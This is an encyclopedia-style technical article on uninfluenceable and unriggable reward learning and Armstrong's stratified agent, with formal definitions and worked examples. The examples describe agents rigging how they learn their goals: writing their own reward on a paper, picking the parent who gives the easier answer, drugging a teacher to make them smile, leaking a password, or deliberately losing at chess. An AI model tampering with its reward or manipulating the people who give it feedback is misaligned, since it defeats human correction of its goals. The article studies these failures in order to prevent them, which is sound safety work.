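# Uninfluenceable reward learning: the formal models and whether they are equivalent

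## How can an agent influence the reward it is learning?

An artificial agent that learns its goal while pursuing it does uninfluenceable reward learning if its own behaviour has no effect on what the goal turns out to be. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the reward it can expect. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into that number. A programmer usually writes this rule before the agent starts, but some agents have to learn it, for example by asking people. A capable agent may then gain by asking in a way that leads people to describe a reward that is easy to earn. From about 2015 onwards, Stuart Armstrong, Tom Everitt and their co-authors proposed several formal models of agents that cannot gain in this way.

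### Why designers let agents learn the reward

Reward functions can be very difficult to write. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), the designer usually starts with a proxy, a simple function that seems to match the user's goals. The agent then finds a behaviour that scores well on the proxy but isn't what the user intended, so the designer adds requirements and tries again. Such exploits are commonly called reward hacking. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) attributes the difficulty to human preferences being too complex to codify.

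The alternative is to infer the reward function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and works out which reward function would explain them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of behaviours. The designer fits a neural network that predicts these choices, then derives a reward function from it. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method emerged for domains where designing a reward function is hard.

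A learner that only observes cannot influence what it learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example, in which a predictor watches a human who is still learning how to act well and estimates the human's reward function at each step, but takes no actions in the human's world. The agent also has no influence if the designer collects all the data before it begins to act. However, a reward function fixed at that point keeps its errors. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes tends to produce catastrophic outcomes. Keeping a human in the loop lets people correct the reward function as the agent discovers exploits, which is why Armstrong and colleagues call that approach particularly powerful.

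### What changes when learning and acting overlap

An agent that learns its reward function online, while already maximising reward, can affect the feedback it learns from, so it may optimise that feedback too. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argues that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it interferes with the learning. He notes that an agent that learns by asking questions could interfere by choosing whom to ask, timing a question for when the respondent is tired, using leading questions or ambiguous words, or, in extreme cases, bribing or threatening people or feeding itself the answers.

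Suppose that a designer gives a new agent one of these instructions:

- Maximise the reward that stood on this paper an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that will stand on this paper in an hour.
- Maximise the reward that would have stood on this paper in an hour, had we not switched you on.

The agent cannot change what was written on the paper an hour ago. It can try to find out by reading the paper or questioning the person who wrote on it. Burning the paper would destroy evidence without changing what had been written.

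Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward is written on a piece of paper an hour from now. The agent can write down the reward that is easiest to earn, and if it takes the instruction literally, doing so is its best plan.

The words "had we not switched you on" prevent this. The agent can still write on the paper, but it can't learn from its own handwriting what people would have written in its absence. It has to infer that from other evidence, such as their habits or earlier drafts. Armstrong and colleagues, who use an envelope instead of the paper, add the condition that the agent properly obeys the instruction. In their terms, learning from the entry of an hour ago or from the hypothetical entry is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the environment alone determines the reward. Learning from the entry of the coming hour is highly *riggable*, meaning that the agent can shift the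 reward function it should expect to learn. A counterfactual agent is one whose reward depends on what would have happened without its interference.

It is easy to slip from one kind of instruction to another without noticing. In his 2018 forum post *Reward function learning*, Armstrong compares this change to replacing a read-only list of what is right with one the agent can also write to. He adds that a read-only list can easily become writable in practice as the agent grows more powerful.

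### Notation

The notation below follows Armstrong and colleagues. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and then receives an observation $o$, both from finite sets. After $m$ steps the history is

$$h_m = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_mo_m.$$

Every run lasts exactly $n$ steps, and $h_n$ is a complete history. A policy $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the agent's next action after each history. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of the next observation after a history and an action; it is deterministic if every such probability is 0 or 1. Together they fix how likely each history is:

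$$P(h_m\mid\pi,\mu)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(a_i\mid h_{i-1},\pi)\,P(o_i\mid h_{i-1}a_i,\mu).$$

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$, a set of probabilities over the possible environments, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)=\frac{P(\mu\mid\xi)\,P(h_m\mid\mu)}{\sum_{\nu}P(\nu\mid\xi)\,P(h_m\mid\nu)}.$$

Here $P(h_m\mid\mu)$ is the probability that $\mu$ produces the observations in $h_m$ if the agent takes the actions in $h_m$. The denominator is the average of this probability over the prior, summed over all possible environments $\nu$. The policy cancels because it gives the same actions the same probabilities in every environment. A prior also predicts the next observation by averaging all the environments' predictions, weighted by the environments' current probabilities, so one can treat $\xi$ as an environment.

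A Bayesian agent cannot expect its own actions to push its beliefs about the environment in a particular direction. Suppose it gives a claim about its environment probability 1/2. An observation may move that probability to 0 or 1, but whatever the agent does to get the observation, the average of the possible later probabilities, each weighted by its chance of occurring, is still 1/2. Armstrong uses this principle, called conservation of expected evidence, as a model for how values ought to change.

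A reward function $R$ is a map from complete histories to real numbers. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ to each reward function after each complete history. This definition is very permissive, and it allows an agent to steer what it learns in ways that it could not steer its beliefs. In *Reward function learning*, a household robot can move two levers, one of which sets its reward function to cooking and the other to washing. A rule that reads the reward function off the lever last moved counts as a learning process, although the robot finds out nothing by moving the lever.

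### The child and its parents

In a smaller example that recurs throughout Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a child asks a parent which of two careers to pursue. The reward function $R_B$ rewards becoming a banker and $R_D$ rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so $R_B$ equals 10 and $R_D$ equals 1 on every history.

The run has a single step. The child takes one of two actions, asking the mother ($M$) or asking the father ($F$), and observes one of two answers, "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$). The four possible histories are $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. There are four deterministic environments, $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the answer the father would give.

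The child takes the first answer it hears as final. In symbols,

$$P(R_B\mid MB,\rho)=P(R_B\mid FB,\rho)=1,\qquad P(R_D\mid MD,\rho)=P(R_D\mid FD,\rho)=1.$$

Suppose the prior gives each environment probability 1/4 and the child hears its mother say "banker". Bayes' rule then gives $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ probability 0, and $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ probability 1/2 each. The child is now certain of its reward function but has learned nothing about what its father would have said.

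### The value of a policy

A learning agent needs a single number by which to compare policies. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect under whichever reward function the agent has learned by the end:

$$V(h_m,\rho,\pi,\xi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n).$$

The calculation scores each complete history that may follow $h_m$ by every reward function that would then be possible under the learning process, and averages those scores. It then averages the results over the histories. In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested an agent of this general type, with a pool of possible utility functions whose probabilities depend on the history of interaction (see *Value learning*).

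If each environment has probability 1/4, asking either parent has the value $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot1=5.5$. If the child instead knows in advance that it is in $\mu_{BD}$, asking the mother has the value 10 and asking the father has the value 1, so a child that maximises value asks its mother. The child learns nothing about either parent by asking, and in effect chooses its own career.

The formula scores a history by the reward function the agent has learned by the end of it. Armstrong's Cake or Death example shows what goes wrong if the agent scores by its present estimate instead. An agent gives probability 1/2 each to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which function is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of $\tfrac12\cdot3=1.5$. If it asks, it bakes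 a cake or causes three deaths, depending on the answer. Scored by its present estimate, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, so it does not ask. Scored by what it will have learned, they are worth 1 and 3, which average 2, so asking is better.

Even with the right formula, the agent can still manipulate what it learns. Suppose it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its estimate stays evenly split between cake and death, and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. This time the fault is in the learning process, which changes the estimate only when someone gives the answer.

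Scoring each reward by the estimate at the moment it arrives causes a different problem, because the agent can switch goals when convenient and earn reward under each. The robot with the levers has two pizzas to cook, worth 1 in total under the cooking reward, and one patch of mud to wash off, worth 1/2 under the washing reward. Each turn before the end subtracts 1/20 from the total. Under moment-by-moment scoring, one of its best plans is to set the lever to cooking, cook, reset it to washing and wash, for a total of $1+\tfrac12-\tfrac{9}{20}=1.05$. Under the formula for $V$, only the final setting counts, and the best plan in *Reward function learning* is to cook, walk to the cooking lever solely to make the cooking count, and then stop, for a total of $1-\tfrac{4}{20}=0.8$.

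### Three senses of "equivalent"

Writers on these models often claim that one of them is equivalent to another, and the word can stand for any of three relations.

Two environments, or two priors, can be equivalent in the sense that they give every history the same probability under every policy. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, describes such environments as ones that an agent cannot tell apart by any actions and observations. For example, one prior puts 1/4 on each of the four parent environments, and another puts 1/2 on $\mu_{BB}$ and 1/2 on $\mu_{DD}$. Under both, each parent says banker with probability 1/2, so a child who can ask only one question will never notice a difference. Yet the parents may disagree under the first prior, while they always agree under the second. Armstrong's stricter relation, counterfactual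 equivalence, separates such cases by also comparing what other actions would have led to.

*Same expected reward function.* After a complete history, the expected reward function of a learning process is the average of the reward functions it considers possible, with their probabilities as weights:

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R.$$

Two processes are equivalent in this sense if these averages agree for every complete history, even if the processes themselves differ. For example, a process that assigns probability 1/2 to each of $R_B$ and $R_D$ has the same expected reward function as one that assigns probability 1 to the blend $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$.

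Two agents are equivalent in *optimal behaviour* if the same policies maximise value for both. $V$ depends on the prior only through the probabilities of histories, and on the learning process only through $e_\rho$. Agents that agree on both therefore assign every policy the same value and have the same optimal behaviour. However, agents can have the same optimal behaviour without agreeing on both. For example, if the rewards for banking and medicine were doubled to 20 and 2, the child's optimal policies would stay the same, but every expected reward function would double.

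## What makes a learning process unriggable or uninfluenceable?

Any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after complete histories counts as a learning process, even one that lets the agent set its own goal by pulling a lever. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that separate learning a goal from choosing one. Their stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, holds when the agent learns its reward function purely by learning which environment it is in. The weaker one, *unriggable*, holds when the agent cannot shift the average of the reward functions it might end up with. Whether a process meets either condition also depends on the agent's prior.

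### Learning about the environment

Suppose that a rule $\eta$ gives each reward function a probability $P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$ in each environment. The agent cannot see the environment directly, but after a complete history it can work out how likely each environment is and average $\eta$ accordingly:

$$P(R\mid h_n,\eta,\xi)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

A learning process $\rho$ is uninfluenceable given the prior $\xi$ if there is some $\eta$ for which

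$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=P(R\mid h_n,\eta,\xi)$$

for every reward function and every complete history. In other words, someone who knew the environment could draw the reward function before the agent's first action, and whatever the agent observed later would only be evidence about that draw. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017), gave the same role to the environment's initial state.

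For example, suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and the agent's reward function is $R_H$ if it shows heads and $R_T$ if it shows tails. The agent gives each reward function a probability of 1/2 unless it chooses to look at the coin, which makes it certain of one. The process is uninfluenceable, with an $\eta$ that assigns $R_H$ to the heads environment and $R_T$ to the tails environment. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's 2020 introduction to the paper, then changes the example so that the agent can set the coin to heads or tails. If the reward function depends on the coin's final face, the agent can now choose its own reward function.

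An uninfluenceable process can still teach the agent the wrong thing. In *Reward function learning*, a robot can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do the opposite of what the adult wants" and "do what the infant wants". A process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable too.

An agent that cannot manipulate its learning process may still have reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and a learning process that gives this function probability 1 after every history. Nothing the agent does will change its reward function, but it can score very well by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that the mathematical condition needs further constraints, probably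 in a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

### Keeping the expected reward function the same

The definition of unriggable uses the expected reward function $e_\rho(h_n)$, the average of the reward functions that remain possible after a complete history. A learning process is unriggable for $\xi$ if, from every history $h_m$ on, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

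is the same for every policy $\pi$. The sum is itself a reward function, namely the one that the agent should expect on average if it follows $\pi$. If two policies give different sums, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, suppose $\rho$ comes from some $\eta$, and work out how likely the agent is to end up with a given $R$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{h_n}P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)
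&=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\sum_{h_n}P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\,P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\\
&=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line replaces $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ with its definition through $\eta$ and changes the order of the sums. The second line follows from conservation of expected evidence and no longer contains the policy. Multiplying by $R$ and summing over all reward functions gives the sum in the definition of unriggable, so that sum cannot depend on the policy either. The converse fails, although Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial version of it for large enough sets of environments.

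The derivation proves more than unriggability. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent cannot change the expected probability of any single reward function, whereas unriggability only requires that the agent cannot change the expected probability-weighted average of the reward functions. The two requirements are equivalent if there are two reward functions, because only one pair of weights produces a given average. With four, the average of $R_1$ and $R_2$ may be the same function as the average of $R_3$ and $R_4$, so the agent could shift probability evenly from the first pair to the second without changing the overall average.

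For an unriggable process, the expected reward function also makes sense before the run is over. Since every policy gives the same sum, one can pick any policy and define

$$e_\rho(h_m,\xi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n).$$

Now let the agent take some action $a$ and then observe $o$. The average over all complete histories is the same as the average over the next observation of what the agent will expect after it:

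$$e_\rho(h_m,\xi)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_mao,\xi).$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Here the equation must hold for every action $a$, so the expected reward function must be a martingale under all of them. If the agent looks at the coin, its expected reward function changes from $\tfrac12R_H+\tfrac12R_T$ to either $R_H$ or $R_T$, which average to the original function. If it doesn't look, the function stays the same. If it sets the coin to heads, the function becomes $R_H$ with certainty, which breaks the equation.

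The martingale property also means that the agent's choices don't depend on whether rewards are scored as they arrive or by the reward function learned at the end. Suppose the household robot cooks two pizzas, worth 1 in total under the cooking reward and nothing under the washing reward, and then asks its owner which task was wanted. If both answers are equally likely, the pizzas are worth $\tfrac12$ when scored on arrival, and either 1 or 0 when scored at the end, which also averages $\tfrac12$. *Reward function learning* proves that, for an unriggable process, the two methods differ only by a constant that the agent's future actions cannot change. The agent can therefore use Q-learning, a standard method that updates the estimated worth of an action as each reward comes in. This equivalence fails for a riggable process, because the agent can later take an action that changes how much an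 earlier reward counts.

### The parents under three priors

The child's learning process, which takes the first answer as final, can have either property or neither, depending on the prior.

| Prior | Expected reward function if the child asks its mother | If it asks its father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi_1$: $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ have probability 1/2 each | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
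| $\xi_2$: all four environments have probability 1/4 | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | unriggable but influenceable |
| $\xi_3$: $\mu_{BD}$ has probability 1 | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

Under $\xi_1$ the parents are certain to agree. Let $\eta$ assign $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$. If the child hears "banker" from either parent, it can rule out $\mu_{DD}$, and $\eta$ then gives $R_B$ probability 1, just as the learning process does. "Doctor" works the same way. The parents already shared an opinion before the child asked, and asking either of them reveals it.

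Under $\xi_2$ the expected reward functions are the same as under $\xi_1$, so the process is unriggable, but no suitable $\eta$ exists. Suppose there were one. After the history $MB$, the environments $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_B$. Hence

$$\tfrac12\bigl(P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BB})+P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})\bigr)=1.$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so $P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})$ must be 1. After the history $FD$, the environments $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_D$, so by the same reasoning $P(R_D\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})$ must also be 1. But $\eta$ cannot give probability 1 to two different reward functions in the same environment, so the process is influenceable.

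In $\mu_{BD}$, then, the child's choice of parent decides its career. It also does in $\mu_{DB}$, but in the opposite direction, and the child has no idea which environment is more likely. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compares this to statistics, where a treatment can affect individual cases even if its average effect is zero. He guesses that an uninfluenceable process resembles one in which the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and an unriggable process resembles one in which it has no effect on average. The parent example fits this well, because switching from the mother to the father turns $R_B$ into $R_D$ in $\mu_{BD}$ and $R_D$ into $R_B$ in $\mu_{DB}$, and the two effects cancel. But the comparison must be about the reward function itself, not the agent's beliefs about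 it, because looking at the coin changes the agent's final beliefs in every environment even though the process is uninfluenceable.

Under $\xi_3$ only $MB$ and $FD$ can occur, and the child picks between them.

In general, asking the mother leads to $R_B$ with probability $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{BD})$, while asking the father leads to $R_B$ with probability $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{DB})$. As Armstrong notes in his 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the process is unriggable exactly when $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally likely. It is uninfluenceable only if both have probability 0.

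### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip determines its side. On heads it plays white and receives $R_W$, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black and receives $1-R_W$. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing the sides.

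The agent receives $R_W$ on heads if it does nothing and on tails if it swaps, so the probability is 1/2 either way. The expected reward function is therefore the same, and the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and can always lose on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 1/2 to 1.

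In an unriggable learning process, the agent can't change the average reward function, but it may still be able to change which reward function goes with which situation. In an uninfluenceable version of the process, heads would mean $R_W$ whatever the agent did before the coin flip.

The example of the robot, the adult and the infant shows the same weakness. Suppose the robot accepts the first answer it gets, and each person is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash", independently of the other. This process is unriggable. But if the infant is closer, the robot gains by asking the infant, even though the infant answers at random.

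### Sacrificing reward with certainty

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Take the prior $\xi_3$ again, and suppose that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. $R_B$ then gives 9 if the child asks its mother and 10 if it asks its father, and $R_D$ gives 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both, but the child asks its mother, because $R_B$ is then the reward function that counts and the child gets 9. If it asked its father, $R_D$ would count and it would get only 1.

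A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (he then called riggable processes "biased") describes a less artificial case. An agent can give a person heroin, or it can ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees a look of ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and that asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is worth 2 more under either conclusion, yet the agent gives the drug, because it expects a value of 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking.

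Armstrong and colleagues define this behaviour as follows. Let $\operatorname{im}(\rho)$ be the set of reward functions that have a positive probability after at least one complete history. A policy $\pi'$ *sacrifices reward with certainty* to a policy $\pi$ on a history $h_m$ if

$$R(h_n)>R(h'_n)$$

for every $R$ in $\operatorname{im}(\rho)$, every complete history $h_n$ that may follow under $\pi$ and every $h'_n$ that may follow under $\pi'$. Even the worst outcome of $\pi$ then beats the best outcome of $\pi'$, no matter which reward function one uses.

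Their Proposition 6 reads: if $\rho$ is unriggable, a policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy. The idea of the proof is simple. Suppose $\pi'$ did sacrifice reward to $\pi$. For each reward function $R$, choose a number $g(R)$ above every score that $\pi'$ can get and below every score that $\pi$ can get. If each reward function has the same expected probability $p_R$ under both policies, then

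$$V(\pi)>\sum_Rp_R\,g(R)>V(\pi'),$$

so $\pi'$ does not maximise value.

This argument covers all uninfluenceable processes, and all unriggable ones with only two reward functions. The definition of unriggable, however, only keeps the average reward function constant, and with more reward functions that is not enough. Suppose an agent takes action $x$ or $y$ and then observes 1 or 2 with equal probability. It learns $R_1$ after $x1$, $R_2$ after $x2$, $R_3$ after $y1$ and $R_4$ after $y2$. The reward functions have these values:

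| | $x1$ | $x2$ | $y1$ | $y2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| $R_2$ | −2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $R_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $R_4$ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The average of $R_1$ and $R_2$ is 0, 0, 3, 3 on the four histories, and so is the average of $R_3$ and $R_4$, so the process is unriggable. Action $x$ always earns 2 and action $y$ always earns 1, so the agent takes $x$. Yet under each of the four reward functions, $y$ does better than $x$ whatever the observations. In their proof, Armstrong and colleagues extend $g$ to blends of reward functions by averaging, but here the same blend would need two different values of $g$. Proposition 6 holds if we also require that the agent cannot change the expected probability of any single reward function.

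Theorem 7 concerns the opposite direction. Many riggable agents never sacrifice reward with certainty. Without the penalty, for instance, the child loses nothing under either reward function by asking its mother. The theorem uses a *relabelling* $\sigma$, which replaces each reward function $R$ with another one, $\sigma(R)$, and respects blends:

$$\sigma\bigl((1-q)R+qR'\bigr)=(1-q)\,\sigma(R)+q\,\sigma(R').$$

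After a relabelling, the agent learns in the same way from the same observations but learns a different reward function. According to the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling leads the agent's optimal policy to sacrifice reward with certainty.

For the child under $\xi_3$, the following relabelling works:

| | Child asks its mother | Child asks its father |
|---|---|---|
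| $\sigma(R_B)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\sigma(R_D)$ | −1 | 0 |

In both rows, asking the father gives a reward 1 higher than asking the mother. But the child asks its mother, because that leads to $\sigma(R_B)$ and a reward of 1, while asking the father leads to $\sigma(R_D)$ and a reward of 0.

The general proof follows the same plan. It starts from the longest history after which the agent can still shift its expected reward function, and picks two actions there that lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling makes one action worse by 1 under every reward function, but the expected reward function that action leads to assigns 2 more to every history following either action, so the agent gives up 1 to gain 2. Armstrong and colleagues also require a relabelling to be one-to-one, whereas this construction maps all the reward functions onto a single line and may merge some of them.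 A slight adjustment makes the map one-to-one and keeps the inequalities strict.

For the other half of the theorem, they argue that relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so Proposition 6 rules out a sacrifice. This half needs the same extra condition as the proposition. Under that condition, the theorem means that a riggable process avoids such sacrifices only if its reward functions happen to have suitable values. Someone designing the process before knowing those values cannot count on this.

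The words "with certainty" also matter. In *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Armstrong points out that an agent with an unriggable process may rightly choose a policy that is worse *in expectation* under every reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct. Doing nothing scores 0 under both. Finding out which is correct and then maximising it scores 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. Under either function, this policy's expected score is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot(-2)=-\tfrac12$, which is worse than doing nothing. But it is still the right choice, because the agent always scores 1 under the function that turns out to be correct.

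### New information and mistaken beliefs

Both properties are relative to a prior, so a change in the agent's beliefs can destroy them. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong considers a case where the child finds a parent's diary before it asks. Suppose the child starts with $\xi_2$, and the diary convinces it that its mother would say "banker" with probability 3/4, but contains nothing about its father. Then $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ have probability 3/8 each, and $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ have probability 1/8 each. Asking the mother now leads to banking with probability 3/4 and asking the father with probability 1/2, so the child can make banking more likely by choosing to ask its mother.

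Under $\xi_1$ the same diary does no harm. It raises the probability of $\mu_{BB}$ to 3/4, and the child will hear "banker" with that probability from either parent. Armstrong concludes that processes that are unriggable but influenceable are unstable, because they depend on probabilities that happen to match, and new information will usually break the match. If the child might find the diary during the run, the process was never unriggable, since the condition must hold after every history, including those where the child has read the diary.

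New abilities can have the same effect as new information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that runs a forum and earns reward for letting in users who have a right to enter. The bot checks this by asking whether they know a password. If the bot can only ask users for the password, the process remains uninfluenceable, because whether a user knows it is a fact about the environment. But if the bot can also tell users things, it has a motive to give them the password while nominally asking for it.

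A prior can also be wrong. Suppose the child believes that its parents agree, as in $\xi_1$, but actually lives in $\mu_{BD}$. By the definition, its learning process is uninfluenceable and it has no motive to prefer asking one parent over the other, yet which parent it asks still decides its career. The commenter who raised the smiling example adds that where an agent clearly can influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out contains strange assumptions, which may make the agent's behaviour unsafe or very inefficient. If the child could ask both parents, it would hear two different answers. Its prior gave that history probability 0, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

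## How does the stratified agent choose its actions?

Sometimes the only available learning process is one the agent can influence, such as reading its goal from a piece of paper that it can also write on. Armstrong's stratified agent still uses such a process, but it works out which goal people would have chosen if it had done nothing and judges its actions by that goal.

The stratified agent combines parts of two other designs, which Armstrong compares in *Learning values versus indifference*. The first is an agent that is uncertain about its values and wants to learn more about them, but also wants to manipulate them. The second is indifferent to changes in its values, so it lets people change them but doesn't care about learning more about them.

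Armstrong posted a first version, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, on 19 August 2016. (Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it.) He soon replaced it with a version that uses causal graphs, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. This second post is now dated 23 May 2017 on the forum, but he posted a reply under it on 30 August 2016, so it must be about nine months older than the listed date.

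### Sorting worlds by what people would have chosen

Armstrong's posts use utility functions, which play the same role here as reward functions. People will choose either $u$ or $v$ as the agent's utility function. Let $I_u$ be 1 if they choose $u$ and 0 if they choose $v$, and let $I_v=1-I_u$. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of $I_uu+I_vv$.

The stratified agent needs a causal graph, in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The descendants of a node are all the nodes that one can reach from it by following arrows. Let $A$ be the node for the agent's action and $\varnothing$ the default action, which here means doing nothing. (Armstrong suggests in *Stratified learning and action* that the default could also be a policy of purely learning human values.) To evaluate an action $a$, the agent goes through these steps:

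1. It draws the graph and finds all the descendants of $A$.
2. It sets $A$ to $\varnothing$ and assumes that people then choose $u$. This assumption is evidence about the world, so the agent updates its probabilities for the other variables.
3. It keeps the updated probabilities for every variable that is not a descendant of $A$ and discards the rest. Call the result $P_{\varnothing,u}$.
4. It sets $A$ to $a$, predicts what follows given $P_{\varnothing,u}$, and calculates the expected value of $u$.
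5. It does the same for $v$, and averages the two results.

The average is the stratified expected utility of $a$:

$$E_s(a)=P(I_u=1\mid\varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)+P(I_v=1\mid\varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,v}(v\mid a).$$

Here $P(I_u=1\mid\varnothing)$ is the probability that people choose $u$ if the agent does nothing. $E_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)$ is the expected value of $u$ if the agent does $a$ in a world where people would otherwise have chosen $u$. The terms with $v$ are defined the same way. The probability that people choose $u$ after the agent does $a$ is not in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability for its own sake.

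One commenter asked how the action could be both $\varnothing$ and $a$. The agent first sets the action to $\varnothing$ to find out what kind of world it is in, then sets it to $a$ to predict what $a$ would do there. The commenter also asked how the agent could still evaluate $u$ after discarding the descendants of $A$. Armstrong replied that people's choice of $u$ is a descendant of $A$, but $u$ itself is just a function, and the agent can estimate its value whether or not people choose it.

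### Why overwriting the paper gains nothing

In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, people have written $u$ or $v$ on a paper, and the agent will read its utility function off the paper in an hour. Let $W_0$ be the entry now, $W_1$ the entry in an hour, and $W$ the utility function that the agent ends up with. The graph is

$$W_0\longrightarrow W_1\longleftarrow A,\qquad W_1\longrightarrow W.$$

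If the agent does nothing, $W_1$ is the same as $W_0$. If it overwrites the paper, $W_1$ depends only on what the agent writes.

Suppose that $W_0$ is equally likely to be $u$ or $v$. Pursuing $u$ achieves $u=1$ and $v=0$, while pursuing $v$ achieves $u=0$ and $v=10$. An ordinary agent expects a utility of $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot10=5.5$ if it leaves the paper alone and 10 if it writes $v$ on it.

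The stratified agent also expects 5.5 if it leaves the paper alone. If it writes $v$, it will read that entry in an hour and pursue $v$. It judges the result by $W_0$, so it gets 10 in the worlds where $W_0$ was $v$ and 0 in the worlds where $W_0$ was $u$. Its stratified expected utility is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot10=5$, which is 0.5 less than if it leaves the paper alone. If the agent remembered the original entry and kept to it, overwriting would not change its expected utility.

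The agent can benefit from looking at the paper early, because the original entry tells it which utility function to pursue. However, it has no particular reason to protect the paper, which it doesn't need once it knows what people would have written. It does care which utility function its later self will follow, so Armstrong describes it as unstable over time.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later design that also removes the effect of tampering from the agent's calculation. People set the agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the agent can either make paperclips or manipulate the terminal to report a huge reward. The agent chooses its actions using a "planning world", a causal graph in which the terminal's future signal has no effect on the reward. Manipulating the terminal is worthless in that graph, so the agent makes paperclips. The stratified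 agent needs an additional counterfactual because it has to estimate what people would have chosen under the default.

### The lottery ticket

Blocking direct overwriting is fairly easy. Armstrong's first post is mainly about a trick that defeats simpler ways of making an agent indifferent to people's choice.

The agent has a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. People will later choose $u$ or $v$ with equal probability. If the ticket loses, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.5. If it wins, the agent waits until people have chosen, then spends the money to raise the chosen utility to 1.

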